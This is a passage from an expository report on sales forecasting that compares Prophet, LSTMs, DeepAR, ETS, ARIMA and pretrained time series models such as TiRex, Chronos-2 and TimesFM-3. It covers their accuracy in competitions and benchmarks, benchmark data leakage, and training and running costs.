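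DeepAR's average error of 12.71% is for the median of 50 trained networks, so a company that trains just one should expect a higher error. EXP, a statistical method, had the same average error. The 200 networks were more accurate than both, but training them for the 1,045 monthly series alone took about two weeks.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

In a competition, each method's inventor chooses the settings, so nobody can blame a poor result on an opponent's careless tuning. The M4 competition, which Makridakis and colleagues launched in 2018, had 100,000 series. Pure machine learning methods mostly did worse than statistical ones, but Smyl won with a single model that combined exponential smoothing and LSTMs, with both parts trained together (Smyl, 2020).

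In Smyl's model, exponential smoothing estimates the current level and seasonal pattern of each series separately. The model divides the series by both, which leaves values near one whether the product sells ten units a month or ten thousand. An LSTM trained on many series forecasts how these values will develop, and the model multiplies the result by the level and seasonal pattern to get the final forecast. A seasonal pattern is specific to a product, and three or four years of data can be enough to estimate it with a few parameters, while the LSTM can learn from the whole collection how trends typically continue or fade.

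The model is also partly decomposable, since a planner can inspect its seasonal pattern but not how the network produces its output. It is therefore hard to treat Smyl's result as evidence that either LSTMs or decomposable models are more accurate.

M4's runner-up used machine learning only to decide how much weight to give each of several statistical forecasts, based on the features of the series. A much simpler entry, the median of four statistical methods, finished sixth, only slightly behind the runner-up. A company without specialists could easily reproduce that simpler entry.

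The M5 competition used daily unit sales of Walmart products, together with prices and calendar events. The winning entry averaged models built from gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. An average of 43 recurrent networks with LSTM layers came third. Global LSTMs can therefore be among the best methods for retail sales when specialists build them, but a tree-based method with good inputs did better in this competition.

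According to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*, exponential smoothing was more accurate than 92.5% of all M5 submissions, even though it used only past sales and the competitors could also use prices and events. A company choosing a method has to consider whether its own analysts would have beaten exponential smoothing.

### Prophet against simpler methods

The first evidence for Prophet came from a single Facebook series in Taylor and Letham's paper. Independent tests on many series were less favorable. Nikolaos Kourentzes compared Prophet with several R packages on M3, measuring errors with MASE. Data Science Central quotes his conclusion that Prophet was "at best" almost 16% worse than exponential smoothing and at worst almost 44%. The quotation comes from a long critique of Prophet by Peter Cotton, who builds forecasting software. The blog post *Forecasting: Benchmarks and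 Practice* quotes Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook, *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, as saying that Prophet "rarely gives better forecast accuracy than alternative approaches".

The largest comparison comes from Nixtla, which develops competing forecasting software and has a commercial interest in the result. It ran automatic ARIMA and Prophet on more than 100,000 series from M3, M4 and a collection of tourism data, and on the series of daily web page visits that Facebook uses to demonstrate Prophet. ARIMA's MAPE was 17% lower than Prophet's, and its sMAPE was 15% lower. Nixtla says that ARIMA was more accurate "in most cases", so Prophet was more accurate in some. It has published the code and the commands to repeat each run, so analysts can check the results themselves.

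The blog post describes a similar test on about 3,000 monthly sales series from the writer's employer, covering mall shops in many countries. It compares Prophet with ARIMA, ETS and another form of exponential smoothing, using Nixtla's software for those three. All three were more accurate than Prophet on average. Prophet was the best of the four for about 13–14% of the shops, whereas four equally good methods would each be best for about 25%. Where Prophet was best, it was often best by a clear margin, so an analyst who can identify such series in advance might still use it for them.

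Cotton also reviewed other published comparisons and found that those favoring Prophet tended to involve one or two series and few competitors, often just ARIMA. For example, Prophet beat a seasonal ARIMA model on air pollution data and a seasonal exponential smoothing model on Kuwait's electricity load. In the comparisons with many series, Prophet usually lost. In a master's thesis that compared four methods, the LSTM was the most accurate about twice as often as Prophet, and seasonal ARIMA clearly beat both. One would expect this pattern if Prophet's successes depended on well-chosen examples, though Cotton's list is not a systematic review.

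His own trials show how Prophet goes wrong. On hospital waiting times recorded every 15 minutes, repeating the last value predicted the next observation more accurately than Prophet did. The waiting time had begun to fall at a different hour from the day before, and Prophet's fitted curve did not adjust. For forecasts further ahead, Prophet began to do better than the last value. On waiting times at Newark Airport, Prophet extended a downward trend until it predicted negative waits. A similar extrapolation for a product with falling sales would predict negative demand.

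Cotton is wrong in one of his criticisms, that Prophet does not use the last 20% of the data to estimate the trend. Prophet does use that data, but by default it places no changepoints there.

Zillow's losses are also weak evidence against Prophet. The American property company lost about $300 million in 2021 after buying homes on the basis of bad price forecasts, and critics often blame Prophet. According to the blog post, they do so because Zillow had asked for experience with Prophet in a job advertisement. The advertisement does not show which model set the prices, and other people blamed more complex machine learning.

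### A 2026 comparison that favors Prophet

*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (January 2026) compared models on one retail series, the total daily sales of a group of shops, using four years for training and one for testing. The result favors Prophet, but a single series provides only limited support. The random forest in the table averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method | Average absolute error, logarithm of sales |
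|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.091 |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 0.225 |
| Random forest | 0.231 |
| ARIMA with a weekly cycle | 0.241 |

*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* reports a MAPE of 1.33% for Prophet, but this is a percentage of the logarithm of sales. The average error of 0.091 on the log scale means that a typical sales forecast was off by about 9%. A typical forecast from automatic ARIMA was off by between 20% and 25%.

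Prophet had an advantage in this comparison because none of the ARIMA models included a yearly cycle, so their year-long forecasts could not account for seasonal changes in summer or at Christmas. Cotton describes an earlier comparison in which Prophet also looked better than automatic ARIMA. When the analyst added a yearly cycle to ARIMA, it was clearly more accurate than Prophet. The 2026 study did not test ETS, an LSTM or a seasonal naive forecast. Repeating the sales from the same weekday a year earlier might have been competitive on such a regular series.

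The data also have problems. The smallest daily total is 316.51 units, although a sum of whole items should be a whole number. The other series in the study, Tesla's share price, has 2,609 daily values from 2015 to 2024. That is exactly the number of weekdays in those ten years, even though American stock exchanges close on public holidays. The study gives December 15, 2024 as the date of the download, 16 days before the series ends. Prophet's win on retail sales and its loss on share prices should both count as weak evidence until someone repeats the test on data whose origin is clear.

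### Whether the tests were fair to Prophet

The best defense of Prophet is that most of these tests used data unlike the kind it was meant for. Facebook recommended it for hourly, daily or weekly observations with several strong seasonal cycles, holidays with known dates, missing values, large outliers and changes of trend, such as those after a product launch. M3 has yearly, quarterly and monthly series, and so does almost all of M4. In monthly totals, the weekly cycle disappears and Black Friday always falls in November. Prophet's distinctive features then help little, while its lack of a term for recent errors still hurts its accuracy.

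This objection makes Kourentzes's result, much of Nixtla's and the test on mall shops weaker evidence about daily sales. They are still relevant to the many companies that plan from monthly records. A company with daily records can avoid the problem by forecasting each day and adding the forecasts into a monthly total, as the mattress brand did.

Prophet can still forecast poorly on daily data. At NAVER, even a moving average beat it on daily sales, although Prophet had no holiday dates in that test. A fairer trial would use many daily series with a known calendar, such as the M5 data. Nixtla's *StatsForecast ETS and Facebook Prophet on Spark (M5)* provides code that runs both ETS and Prophet on these series, which an analyst could adapt to add holidays and test other methods.

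Standard ETS has no term for holidays that change date. A model with one could easily be the better choice for a shop whose sales triple in the week before Easter. ARIMA can also take holiday inputs, so needing them is not enough reason to choose Prophet.

Another defense of Prophet is that Taylor and Letham built it for analysts to tune and correct, while a benchmark runs it thousands of times with no analyst involved. In their 2017 announcement, they warned that completely automatic forecasting can be brittle and too inflexible to include useful assumptions. No benchmark measures how much an analyst's corrections improve Prophet's accuracy.

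But poor settings alone do not explain the results. Nixtla chose Prophet's settings by testing them on past dates, while ARIMA relied on a standard selection criterion, and ARIMA still won overall. The blog post's shop forecasts also came from a tuned Prophet. Facebook claimed in its announcement, quoted by Data Science Central, that forecasts with Prophet's default settings were often as accurate as those of skilled forecasters. The benchmarks are a reasonable test of that claim, at least for the kinds of data they cover.

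Prophet has not been tested on a large scale when used by an analyst with inside knowledge. A fair comparison would have the same analyst apply the same knowledge to ARIMA or exponential smoothing too. She could give ARIMA the holiday dates, and with either method she could start the training data after a known break.

### Why beating an LSTM is not enough

A company that compares only an LSTM and Prophet on one product's sales could choose Prophet as the more accurate and still get clearly worse forecasts than a standard method such as exponential smoothing would give. The LSTM that Makridakis and colleagues fitted to single series in 2018 had a MASE 53% higher than that of ETS, and Kourentzes found Prophet 16% to 44% worse than exponential smoothing on the same measure. The two tests used different horizons and different parts of M3, so the percentages do not reliably rank Prophet against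 the LSTM.

It is also a mistake to judge recurrent networks in general by one LSTM that loses to Prophet on one product. DeepAR matched or beat ETS on M3, and Smyl's hybrid won M4. A company with hundreds of series that rejects neural networks after testing one on a single series has not tested a global model, which is the kind that does well. Before choosing Prophet for its accuracy, a company with a few products should at least compare it with ETS, ARIMA and the average of the two, and one with many products should also include a global model.

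## Pretrained forecasters that need no training by the company

A company with four products does not have thousands of series to pool, but it can download a network that another organization has trained on millions. This pretrained forecaster, also called a time series foundation model, takes the company's sales history as input and returns a forecast without any change to its weights. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes this approach as a shift from estimating a new model for each dataset to giving a finished model the right input. Forecasting a series that was not in the training data is called zero-shot forecasting.

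Researchers at the Austrian company NXAI and Johannes Kepler University Linz built one of these models, TiRex, from a redesigned LSTM. The first version appeared in 2025 and TiRex-2 in July 2026. Amazon's Chronos-2 (October 2025) and Google's TimesFM-3 (August 2026) are transformers, networks that compare the parts of their input with one another instead of reading them in order with a running memory.

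### From sales history to forecast

The developer trains the network once, on a very large collection of series. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that Google trained the model on more than a trillion data points. *Chronos-2*, by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), describes about 50 million series made by mixing real records, such as electricity use, taxi trips and Wikipedia page views, plus more than 20 million synthetic series. One generator of the synthetic series adds or multiplies together a random trend, a random seasonal pattern and noise, so part of the training data is structured much like Prophet's formula.

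The company then supplies its own history. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, explain how their model processes it. The software first rescales the series, so that one network can handle products of any size:

scaled value = arcsinh((sales − average) / standard deviation)

The arcsinh function leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones. If monthly sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, standardizing turns a month with 110 sales into 0.5 and a Christmas peak of 200 into 5. Arcsinh then turns these values into 0.48 and 2.31.

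Next, the software cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers. Three years of sales make about 35 patches if the data are daily, but only two if they are monthly. The main network processes the patches in order and updates its memory after each one.

For each future date, the model outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Podest and colleagues train each quantile with its own penalty. For the 90th percentile, every unit by which demand exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the penalty, and every unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. This penalty is lowest when demand exceeds the forecast only one time in ten. The software then reverses the scaling to turn the results back into units sold.

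A planner can use the 90th percentile for next month as a stock level, but adding up the 90th percentiles of four weeks would usually give too high a level for the whole month, because demand is unlikely to be near the top of its range in all four weeks. DeepAR's simulated futures solve this problem. Chronos-2 gives a separate range for each date, which Ansari and colleagues list as a limitation.

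### A redesigned LSTM against transformers

LSTMs are good at tracking the state of a series, but *TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) describes them as weak at in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the input without changing the weights. The TiRex model uses the xLSTM, a redesign that improves this ability. The xLSTM replaces the LSTM's sigmoid function with an exponential one (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Unlike a sigmoid gate, which cannot exceed 1, an exponential gate can take any positive value, so a single new observation can outweigh everything already in the memory. This could help after a sudden change in sales.

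TiRex also avoids recursive forecasting by treating future patches as missing values. Its developers trained the network to forecast across such gaps by blanking out runs of patches.

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 connect the patches through attention, which calculates how relevant each patch is to the others. They also use attention between series, so a company can forecast related products together and get some of the benefit of pooling without training a model. Ansari and colleagues recommend testing this on past dates first, because it can make forecasts worse when the products have little in common. TiRex-2 has a similar mechanism.

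For a company with monthly data, the choice between memory and attention probably matters little, since there are only two or three patches to connect. TiRex-2 uses 38 million weights to forecast a single series, compared with 120 million in Chronos-2 and 330 million in TimesFM-3. *TempoPFN* (2025) describes another recurrent model, trained only on synthetic series.

### Scores on public benchmarks

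Developers mostly report results on two collections of tests. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced the older one, which has 97 tasks and, according to *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025), more than 144,000 series from seven fields, including sales. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues introduced the newer one in *fev-bench* (2025). It has 100 tasks, 46 of which include additional inputs such as promotions. Ansari and colleagues also used Chronos-Bench-II, a set of 27 tasks with mostly short histories, averaging fewer than 300 observations.

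The table gives skill scores from Ansari and colleagues, plus the fev-bench score Podest and colleagues report for TiRex-2. A skill score of 30% means a model's MASE was 30% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, as a geometric average over all tasks.

| Method | fev-bench | Chronos-Bench-II (short histories) | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| TiRex-2 | 33.7% | – | – |
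| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.3% | 23.3% | 29.5% |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 22.2% | 27.6% |
| DeepAR, trained for each task | 17.5% | 18.4% | −34.3% |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 15.7% | 19.6% | −52.6% |
| ARIMA | 11.2% | 16.0% | −7.4% |
| ETS | 2.3% | – | −21.2% |

On fev-bench, Chronos-2's average error was 27% below ARIMA's and 34% below ETS's. On the short histories, which are closer to what most companies have, its error was 12% below ARIMA's and 9% below the statistical ensemble's. The original TiRex's error on those histories was only 3% below the ensemble's. GIFT-Eval is less relevant to planners because it emphasizes frequent readings and long horizons, and some of its tasks require forecasts 900 steps ahead.

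The statistical methods were at a disadvantage on fev-bench. ARIMA failed to produce a forecast on ten of the 100 tasks and the ensemble on eleven, and they received the seasonal naive score for each failure. Chronos-2 could also use additional inputs and related series, but these explain only a small part of its lead, since its score was 4.1 points lower without them.

These are vendors' tests, and Amazon researchers led the development of both Chronos-2 and fev-bench. Vendors' results are more convincing when they favor a competitor, as when Podest and colleagues found Chronos-2 slightly ahead of their own TiRex-2 on fev-bench. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduces another competing model and ranks it sixth on fev-bench in September 2026, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. Google says that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and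 a third benchmark. IBM Research has also claimed first place on GIFT-Eval for one of its models, but only among zero-shot models that others can replicate and that have no leaked test data.

The scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they do not show how the models perform on weekly or daily sales. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on monthly German consumer prices in 110 product groups. It was about as accurate as ARIMA and ETS when it forecast each group separately, but more accurate than both for most groups when it forecast related groups together, both three and twelve months ahead.

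### Two to four years of monthly sales

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), an independent study by statisticians at Alexandria University, tested the methods on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. Each method received the last 24 months, the last 48 months or the full history, which was typically 281 months, and forecast the next 18 months. The table gives the average MASE.

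| Method | 24 months | 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| ETS | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

With two years of data, TiRex's error was 13% below ARIMA's, 9% below that of ETS and 6% below that of the average of three statistical methods. With four years, the average was as accurate as TiRex. A company with three years of monthly sales can therefore expect little or no gain from TiRex over a simple combination of statistical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the differences with two years of data were statistically significant.

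Their experiments with artificial series help explain why ARIMA and ETS do badly on two years of data. In one, they generated seasonal series from an ETS process and used automatic ETS software to forecast them from 24 months of data. The software never selected a seasonal model, even though 24 months exceeds the 17-month minimum that Hyndman and Kostenko derived. Its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. An analyst who knows that sales are seasonal can avoid this failure by requiring a seasonal model or by using Prophet with a yearly cycle.

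Longer histories can reverse the ranking. With at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Real series rarely follow a single process so closely, and on the full M4 histories the two were about equally accurate. Smyl's winning hybrid from 2018 was still slightly more accurate on these 1,000 series than any of the pretrained models.

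### Whether the models had seen the test data

A pretrained forecaster can score well on a public benchmark because its training data included the test series. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marcel Meyer and others that examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. The study found that an overlap of 0.1% can change MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points.

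The problem affects the results above. Ansari and colleagues list all 48,000 monthly M4 series among Chronos-2's training data, so its M4 scores are not strictly zero-shot, even if the developers held back the final months. The training data Google has documented for TimesFM-3 exclude the monthly M4 series, but Google has not documented the model's synthetic data. Many fev-bench tasks come from public forecasting competitions, as *Falcon-X* (2026) notes, and any developer could have downloaded those datasets.

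Developers have tried to prevent leakage. GIFT-Eval comes with a training collection that does not overlap with its tests. Podest and colleagues trained a separate copy of TiRex-2 for each benchmark and removed the overlapping datasets from its training data. They also trained a copy on the earlier parts of GIFT-Eval's series, but not on the test periods, which lowered the error by about 3%. This improvement was much smaller than the pretrained models' lead over ARIMA on that benchmark.

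Ansari and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the models do not depend on leaked data. They trained a version of Chronos-2 on synthetic series alone, so it could not have memorized any real sales record. Its skill score on the short histories was 24.6%, compared with 25.0% for the version also trained on real data, at the same stage of training. Both beat the statistical ensemble, which scored 19.6%. On fev-bench, leaving out the real data lowered the score from 35.2% to 32.9%.

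A test on past sales can overstate a pretrained model's accuracy, even though a company's private sales records are unlikely to be in the model's training data. TimesFM-3's training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, which would show how the pandemic changed people's habits. If a company tests the model on its sales from 2020, the model may have an advantage that it will not have in the next crisis. The company can avoid this by testing on sales from after the model's release.

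### Results on newer data

Ebrahim and colleagues also had each method forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.54, followed by TiRex and the average of statistical methods at 0.56 and TimesFM-3 at 0.61. The differences between these methods were not statistically significant. TimesFM-3's average was higher partly because, on a few series such as short-term interest rates, it forecast that a recent movement would continue much further than it did.

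The pretrained models' large benchmark lead over ARIMA did not appear in this test. But each method had 20 years of monthly history, which gave ARIMA plenty of data to fit, and interest rates and price indexes behave differently from a product's sales. The test shows that pretrained models do not always win on new monthly data, but it does not show how accurate they would be on 36 months of sales from 2025 and 2026.

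*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) argues for benchmarks that keep adding new data, because fixed public datasets can leak into models' training data. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a benchmark that accepts forecasts only before the outcomes exist and has collected forecasts for 186 energy series. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) reports that another benchmark, Impermanent, tests models including Chronos-2 on activity at the software site GitHub. Neither TS-Arena nor Impermanent covers sales yet.

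### Slow sellers, sudden changes and saturated markets

For products that sell nothing in most months, a pretrained model's usual point forecast, the median, can be useless. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated an item that sells in 30% of months, five units at a time on average. Mean demand is 1.5 units a month, but the median is zero. All five pretrained models they tested produced median forecasts close to zero, so a company that stocked to these forecasts would keep running out. Forecasting zero every month had an even lower error, as measured by MASE.

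Ebrahim and colleagues removed most of the bias by averaging TimesFM-3's nine quantiles instead of taking the median. The model, which has 330 million weights, was then about as accurate as the average of past sales and as Croston's method, a standard technique for slow sellers. A company gains little from using such a large model if the average of past sales works equally well.

The models handled sudden changes better. In another simulation, the level of a series jumped by ten times its usual noise 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the statistical methods. Its 80% ranges were about half as wide as theirs and contained the actual value 83–89% of the time. The simulation tests how well a model adapts after a jump, since no method can predict one that has not happened.

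The models failed more badly on growth that levels off. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series from a logistic curve, the same shape as Prophet's saturating trend. Once the series had flattened out near 200, they asked the models to forecast the next 48 months. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last month, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. Repeating the last value was far more accurate. The researchers could not establish why the models forecast a decline.

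### What the company still has to do

The objections about training time and data are much weaker when the company doesn't have to train the model. Ansari and colleagues say that Chronos-2's accuracy deteriorates with fewer than about ten observations, so a company with three years of monthly sales (36 observations) has enough data to use it. They still recommend comparing it with statistical methods on short monthly records. Trying a model also takes little programming. Dai, Bader and Gysi (*Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, 2026) added TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 to Darts, a widely used forecasting library, where users can switch to any of the three by changing the model's name.

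As of September 2026, the license for TimesFM-3's weights prohibited commercial use, so a business would need a separate agreement with Google. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex-2 have the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. According to *TiRex-2*, NXAI charges for a version of the model with extra features, such as training on a company's own data.

The company also has to supply its calendar of holidays and promotions and any planned price changes. TiRex-2, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 accept such inputs, whereas the original TiRex takes only past sales. *t0* (2026) reports that giving its model inputs with known future values raised its skill score by 6.3 points on the fev-bench tasks that had them. The model estimates the effect of a promotion from earlier promotions in the history, so a company that has never run one gains nothing from entering promotion dates.

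Extra inputs do not always make forecasts more accurate. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an input, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal tests. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) measures how much extra inputs help Prophet, an LSTM and TimesFM-3 forecast a university building's electricity use. The inputs lowered Prophet's average error by 5.31 kilowatt-hours, the LSTM's by 0.77 and TimesFM-3's by only 0.04. TimesFM-3 could apparently infer the daily and weekly routine from past consumption, but on holidays the inputs cut its error from 34.4 to 24.8 kilowatt-hours.

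There is little direct evidence on whether pretrained models forecast sales better than Prophet. Neither Ansari and colleagues nor Ebrahim and colleagues tested Prophet. ARIMA beat Prophet in Nixtla's large comparison and Chronos-2 beat ARIMA on the benchmarks, so Chronos-2 would probably beat Prophet on average. But those comparisons used different data, and Prophet might do better on daily sales with strong holiday effects.

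Pretrained forecasters are still black boxes. A planner can change a promotion date and see how the forecast responds, but none of the weights represents the effect of December or Black Friday. The company also cannot inspect all the data the model learned from. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that when TimesFM-3 forecasts badly, there is nothing to examine, and that this may matter more than accuracy where a company has to justify its forecasts to a regulator.

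## Measured training time and running cost

A company that trains its own forecasting model pays for the computing needed to fit it, search for good settings and refit it as new sales data come in, and for the staff who do this work. Pillai and Nazir say their LSTM took eight to ten times as long to train as Prophet, but they do not separate these costs. Other researchers have measured the computing costs, though rarely all three together, and have not measured staff time.

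### Fitting a model once

In their 2018 test, Makridakis and colleagues timed how long each method took to fit and forecast a monthly series on a desktop computer. They published the times as multiples of the time needed by Naive 2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

| Method | Multiple of the naive method's time |
|---|---|
| Theta | 6 |
| Simple recurrent network | 23 |
| ETS | 34 |
| ARIMA | 44 |
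| LSTM | 49 |
| Feed-forward network | 83 |

The LSTM took only 11% longer than ARIMA and 43% longer than ETS. But this was the six-unit network with the same settings for every series, whereas the ARIMA and ETS times include choosing a model for each series. The feed-forward network is simpler than the LSTM but took longer, probably because its time includes testing five input lengths. The LSTM also ran in different software from most of the other methods, which could easily account for the 11% gap between it and ARIMA.

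Nixtla timed Prophet against its own ETS software on the 30,490 daily series from the M5 competition, using 11 rented machines with eight processor cores each. Prophet took 18.2 minutes and ETS took 7.5, or about 3.2 and 1.3 seconds of one core's time per series. In Nixtla's *Forecast the M5 dataset*, ETS took 5.5 minutes with different software for distributing the work. The comparison favored ETS because Prophet fitted both yearly and weekly cycles, while ETS fitted only the weekly cycle and Nixtla fixed its type of trend and season in advance. Prophet's error was also 13% higher than ETS's.

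With Prophet's measured time, the ratio at the mattress brand can be turned into hours and money. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, use a cloud price of $0.05 for an hour on one core. If an LSTM takes eight to ten times as long as Prophet's 3.2 seconds, the totals are:

| Task | Prophet | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Fit 4 products on one core | 13 seconds | About 2 minutes |
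| Fit 10,000 products on eight cores | 66 minutes | 9 to 11 hours |
| Refit 10,000 products every day for a year | $160 | $1,300 to $1,600 |

For a company with four products, like the mattress brand, the difference is trivial. A company that refits 10,000 products every night might not have its LSTM forecasts by morning if it uses a single machine. The fits can run in parallel, so it could rent ten machines for a tenth of the time at about the same price. This is why Taylor and Letham found computing the easier part of forecasting at scale. Nixtla (2022) reports fitting a million automatic ARIMA models in 35 minutes on 2,000 processors, which would cost about $58 at the same rate.

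### One network for many series

A global network is trained on all the series together, so its training time is spread over them. For their 2022 follow-up, Makridakis and colleagues needed 9,064 minutes to train 50 copies of DeepAR on the 1,045 monthly series and make the forecasts, or about 181 minutes per copy. They report 34 minutes for ETS, so one copy took about five times as long and all 50 took 267 times as long. A company that trains one copy saves 98% of the time but loses the accuracy gained by taking the median of 50 forecasts.

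The 34 minutes for ETS may not be a new measurement. In the 2018 test, ETS took about 34 times as long as the naive forecast, and the times for ARIMA and two older networks also match their 2018 multiples. Makridakis and colleagues may have reused those multiples and counted the naive forecast as one minute. On similar monthly data, Petropoulos and colleagues measured about 0.8 seconds per series for a standard version of ETS, or about 14 minutes for 1,045 series. By that estimate, one copy of DeepAR took about 13 times as long as ETS, although the computers differed.

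The ensemble of 200 networks produced the most accurate forecasts but took the longest, at 20,680 minutes. That is 265 times the 78 minutes reported for ETS and ARIMA together. The ensemble's sMAPE was 0.56 percentage points lower than that of the averaged ETS and ARIMA forecasts.

Much of that time did little to improve accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues found that about 75 networks were nearly as accurate as 200 and took about a third of the computation. On the full M3 collection, DeepAR and the feed-forward networks together had an sMAPE of 12.25%, compared with 12.27% for all four types. These two types accounted for only half of the training time on the 1,045 monthly series. *The cost of ensembling* reports a similar result for two large collections of retail sales, where averaging two or three global models often came close to the best accuracy.

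### Searching for settings

Choosing DeepAR's settings took Makridakis and colleagues 3,193 hours, 21 times as long as training all 50 copies of the model. Tuning all four types of network took 7,289 hours, about 304 days of computing. They left these hours out of their training times because the total depends on how many settings researchers try and how experienced they are. A company still has to pay for tuning, although leaving it out makes sense when comparing methods.

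Zanotti (2025), in *Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?*, assumes a cloud price of $3.50 an hour for a machine with a graphics processor. At that price, training one copy of DeepAR would cost about $11, training 50 copies $530, and searching for settings $11,200. A company does not have to repeat the search every month, and it can reduce its cost by starting from published settings. Zanotti took many of his from the winners of forecasting competitions.

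Statistical methods need a search too, because the software has to choose a version of ETS or ARIMA. Petropoulos and colleagues varied the size of this search on 50,045 monthly series from three forecasting competitions. They also trained LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted decision trees, on all the series together. In the table, ARIMA's order is the total number of past values and past errors in its formula.

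| Method | Versions tried | Seconds per series | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, order up to 1 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.962 |
| ARIMA, order up to 2 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.938 |
| ARIMA, order up to 4 | 70 | 4.3 | 0.931 |
| ARIMA, order up to 8 | 495 | 255 | 0.941 |
| ETS, all versions | 19 | 1.3 | 1.046 |
| ETS, reduced set | 8 | 0.4 | 0.942 |
| LightGBM | 240 | 7.7 | 0.921 |

Raising ARIMA's maximum order from 2 to 8 made the search take about 1,800 times as long and the forecasts slightly worse. Overfitting is a likely cause of the worse forecasts. For ETS, the reduced set took 71% less time than the full set and had a 10% lower error, mainly because it left out versions whose trend grows by a constant percentage, which can produce absurd forecasts. LightGBM was the most accurate method. Its error was 2.2% lower than that of the reduced ETS set, but it took about 21 times as long, including the search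 for its settings.

A pretrained forecaster avoids training and most of the search for a model. In Nixtla's May 2026 test, *automl vs timegpt*, software that trains and selects models automatically took 2 hours and 46 minutes for 491 series, while TimeGPT, the pretrained model Nixtla sells, took 37 seconds. Nixtla also reports that TimeGPT forecast 145,063 series of Wikipedia page views in 6.6 minutes. These are the seller's own figures, and they leave out the original training, whose cost Nixtla has to recover through its prices.

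### Refitting on schedule

Many companies retrain their models whenever new sales data arrive. Zanotti tested whether they need to, using ten global models on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. He retrained the models at intervals from one week to a year and made forecasts with them throughout a test year.

Retraining every two weeks instead of weekly roughly halved the computing time, and retraining monthly often cut it by 75%. But the neural networks' computing time on the daily data stopped falling at about half that of weekly retraining, possibly because the measured time includes making the forecasts, which takes just as long however rarely the company retrains.

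With less frequent retraining, accuracy stayed almost the same for most models on the daily series and improved on the weekly series. Going a year without retraining raised the error by less than 5% for nearly all the models. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that global models tolerate infrequent retraining better than local ones do. Global models' forecasts for a given date also changed little from one update to the next, which is useful to a factory that has already ordered materials.

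Zanotti warns that demand was fairly stable in both collections. A model trained months earlier could be badly wrong after a sudden change, such as the first lockdown. He suggests monitoring the errors and retraining when they pass a threshold. This is similar to the break detection that helped the LSTM at the delivery company Stuart.

His results give some support to the complaint about LSTMs. He left the LSTM out of the daily test because it would have taken too much computing. On the weekly data, where he did include it, neural networks and other methods usually took about the same time. Only the random forest stood out, running more than ten times slower than the rest.

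### The bill for a billion forecasts and for 10,000

Large retailers have the most to gain from cheaper methods. Walmart's 5,000 shops can each stock 200,000 products, so it may need a billion forecasts at a time. Petropoulos and colleagues estimated the cost of producing that many forecasts once, based on their tests on the M5 data. The error measure in the table is similar to MASE but uses squared errors, which suits products that often sell nothing.

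| Method | Error | Seconds per series | Cost of a billion forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM ensemble | 0.717 | 0.71 | $9,850 |
| ETS, six versions | 0.713 | 0.60 | $8,400 |
| ETS, four versions | 0.714 | 0.42 | $5,800 |

Choosing the cheapest method instead of the LightGBM ensemble would save Walmart about $1.5 million a year if it made these forecasts every day. Petropoulos and colleagues quote a data science director at Walmart Labs, who worried that the computing burden of using many models "may become too great".

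The same saving for a company with 10,000 products would be about $15 a year. Zanotti scaled his costs to a billion series and estimated that weekly retraining on daily data would cost about $750,000 over the year for an average global model. For the 28,298 series he tested, the same retraining would cost about $21 and take six hours on his machine.

The environmental savings also depend on scale. Petropoulos and colleagues ran the full and reduced versions of ETS on Google's cloud service, which reports carbon emissions. For 50,045 series, the reduced version saved the equivalent of 0.371 kilograms of carbon dioxide. They calculate that a retailer making 40 billion forecasts a day would save about 108,000 tonnes a year. A company that forecasts 10,000 products once a month would save less than a kilogram a year.

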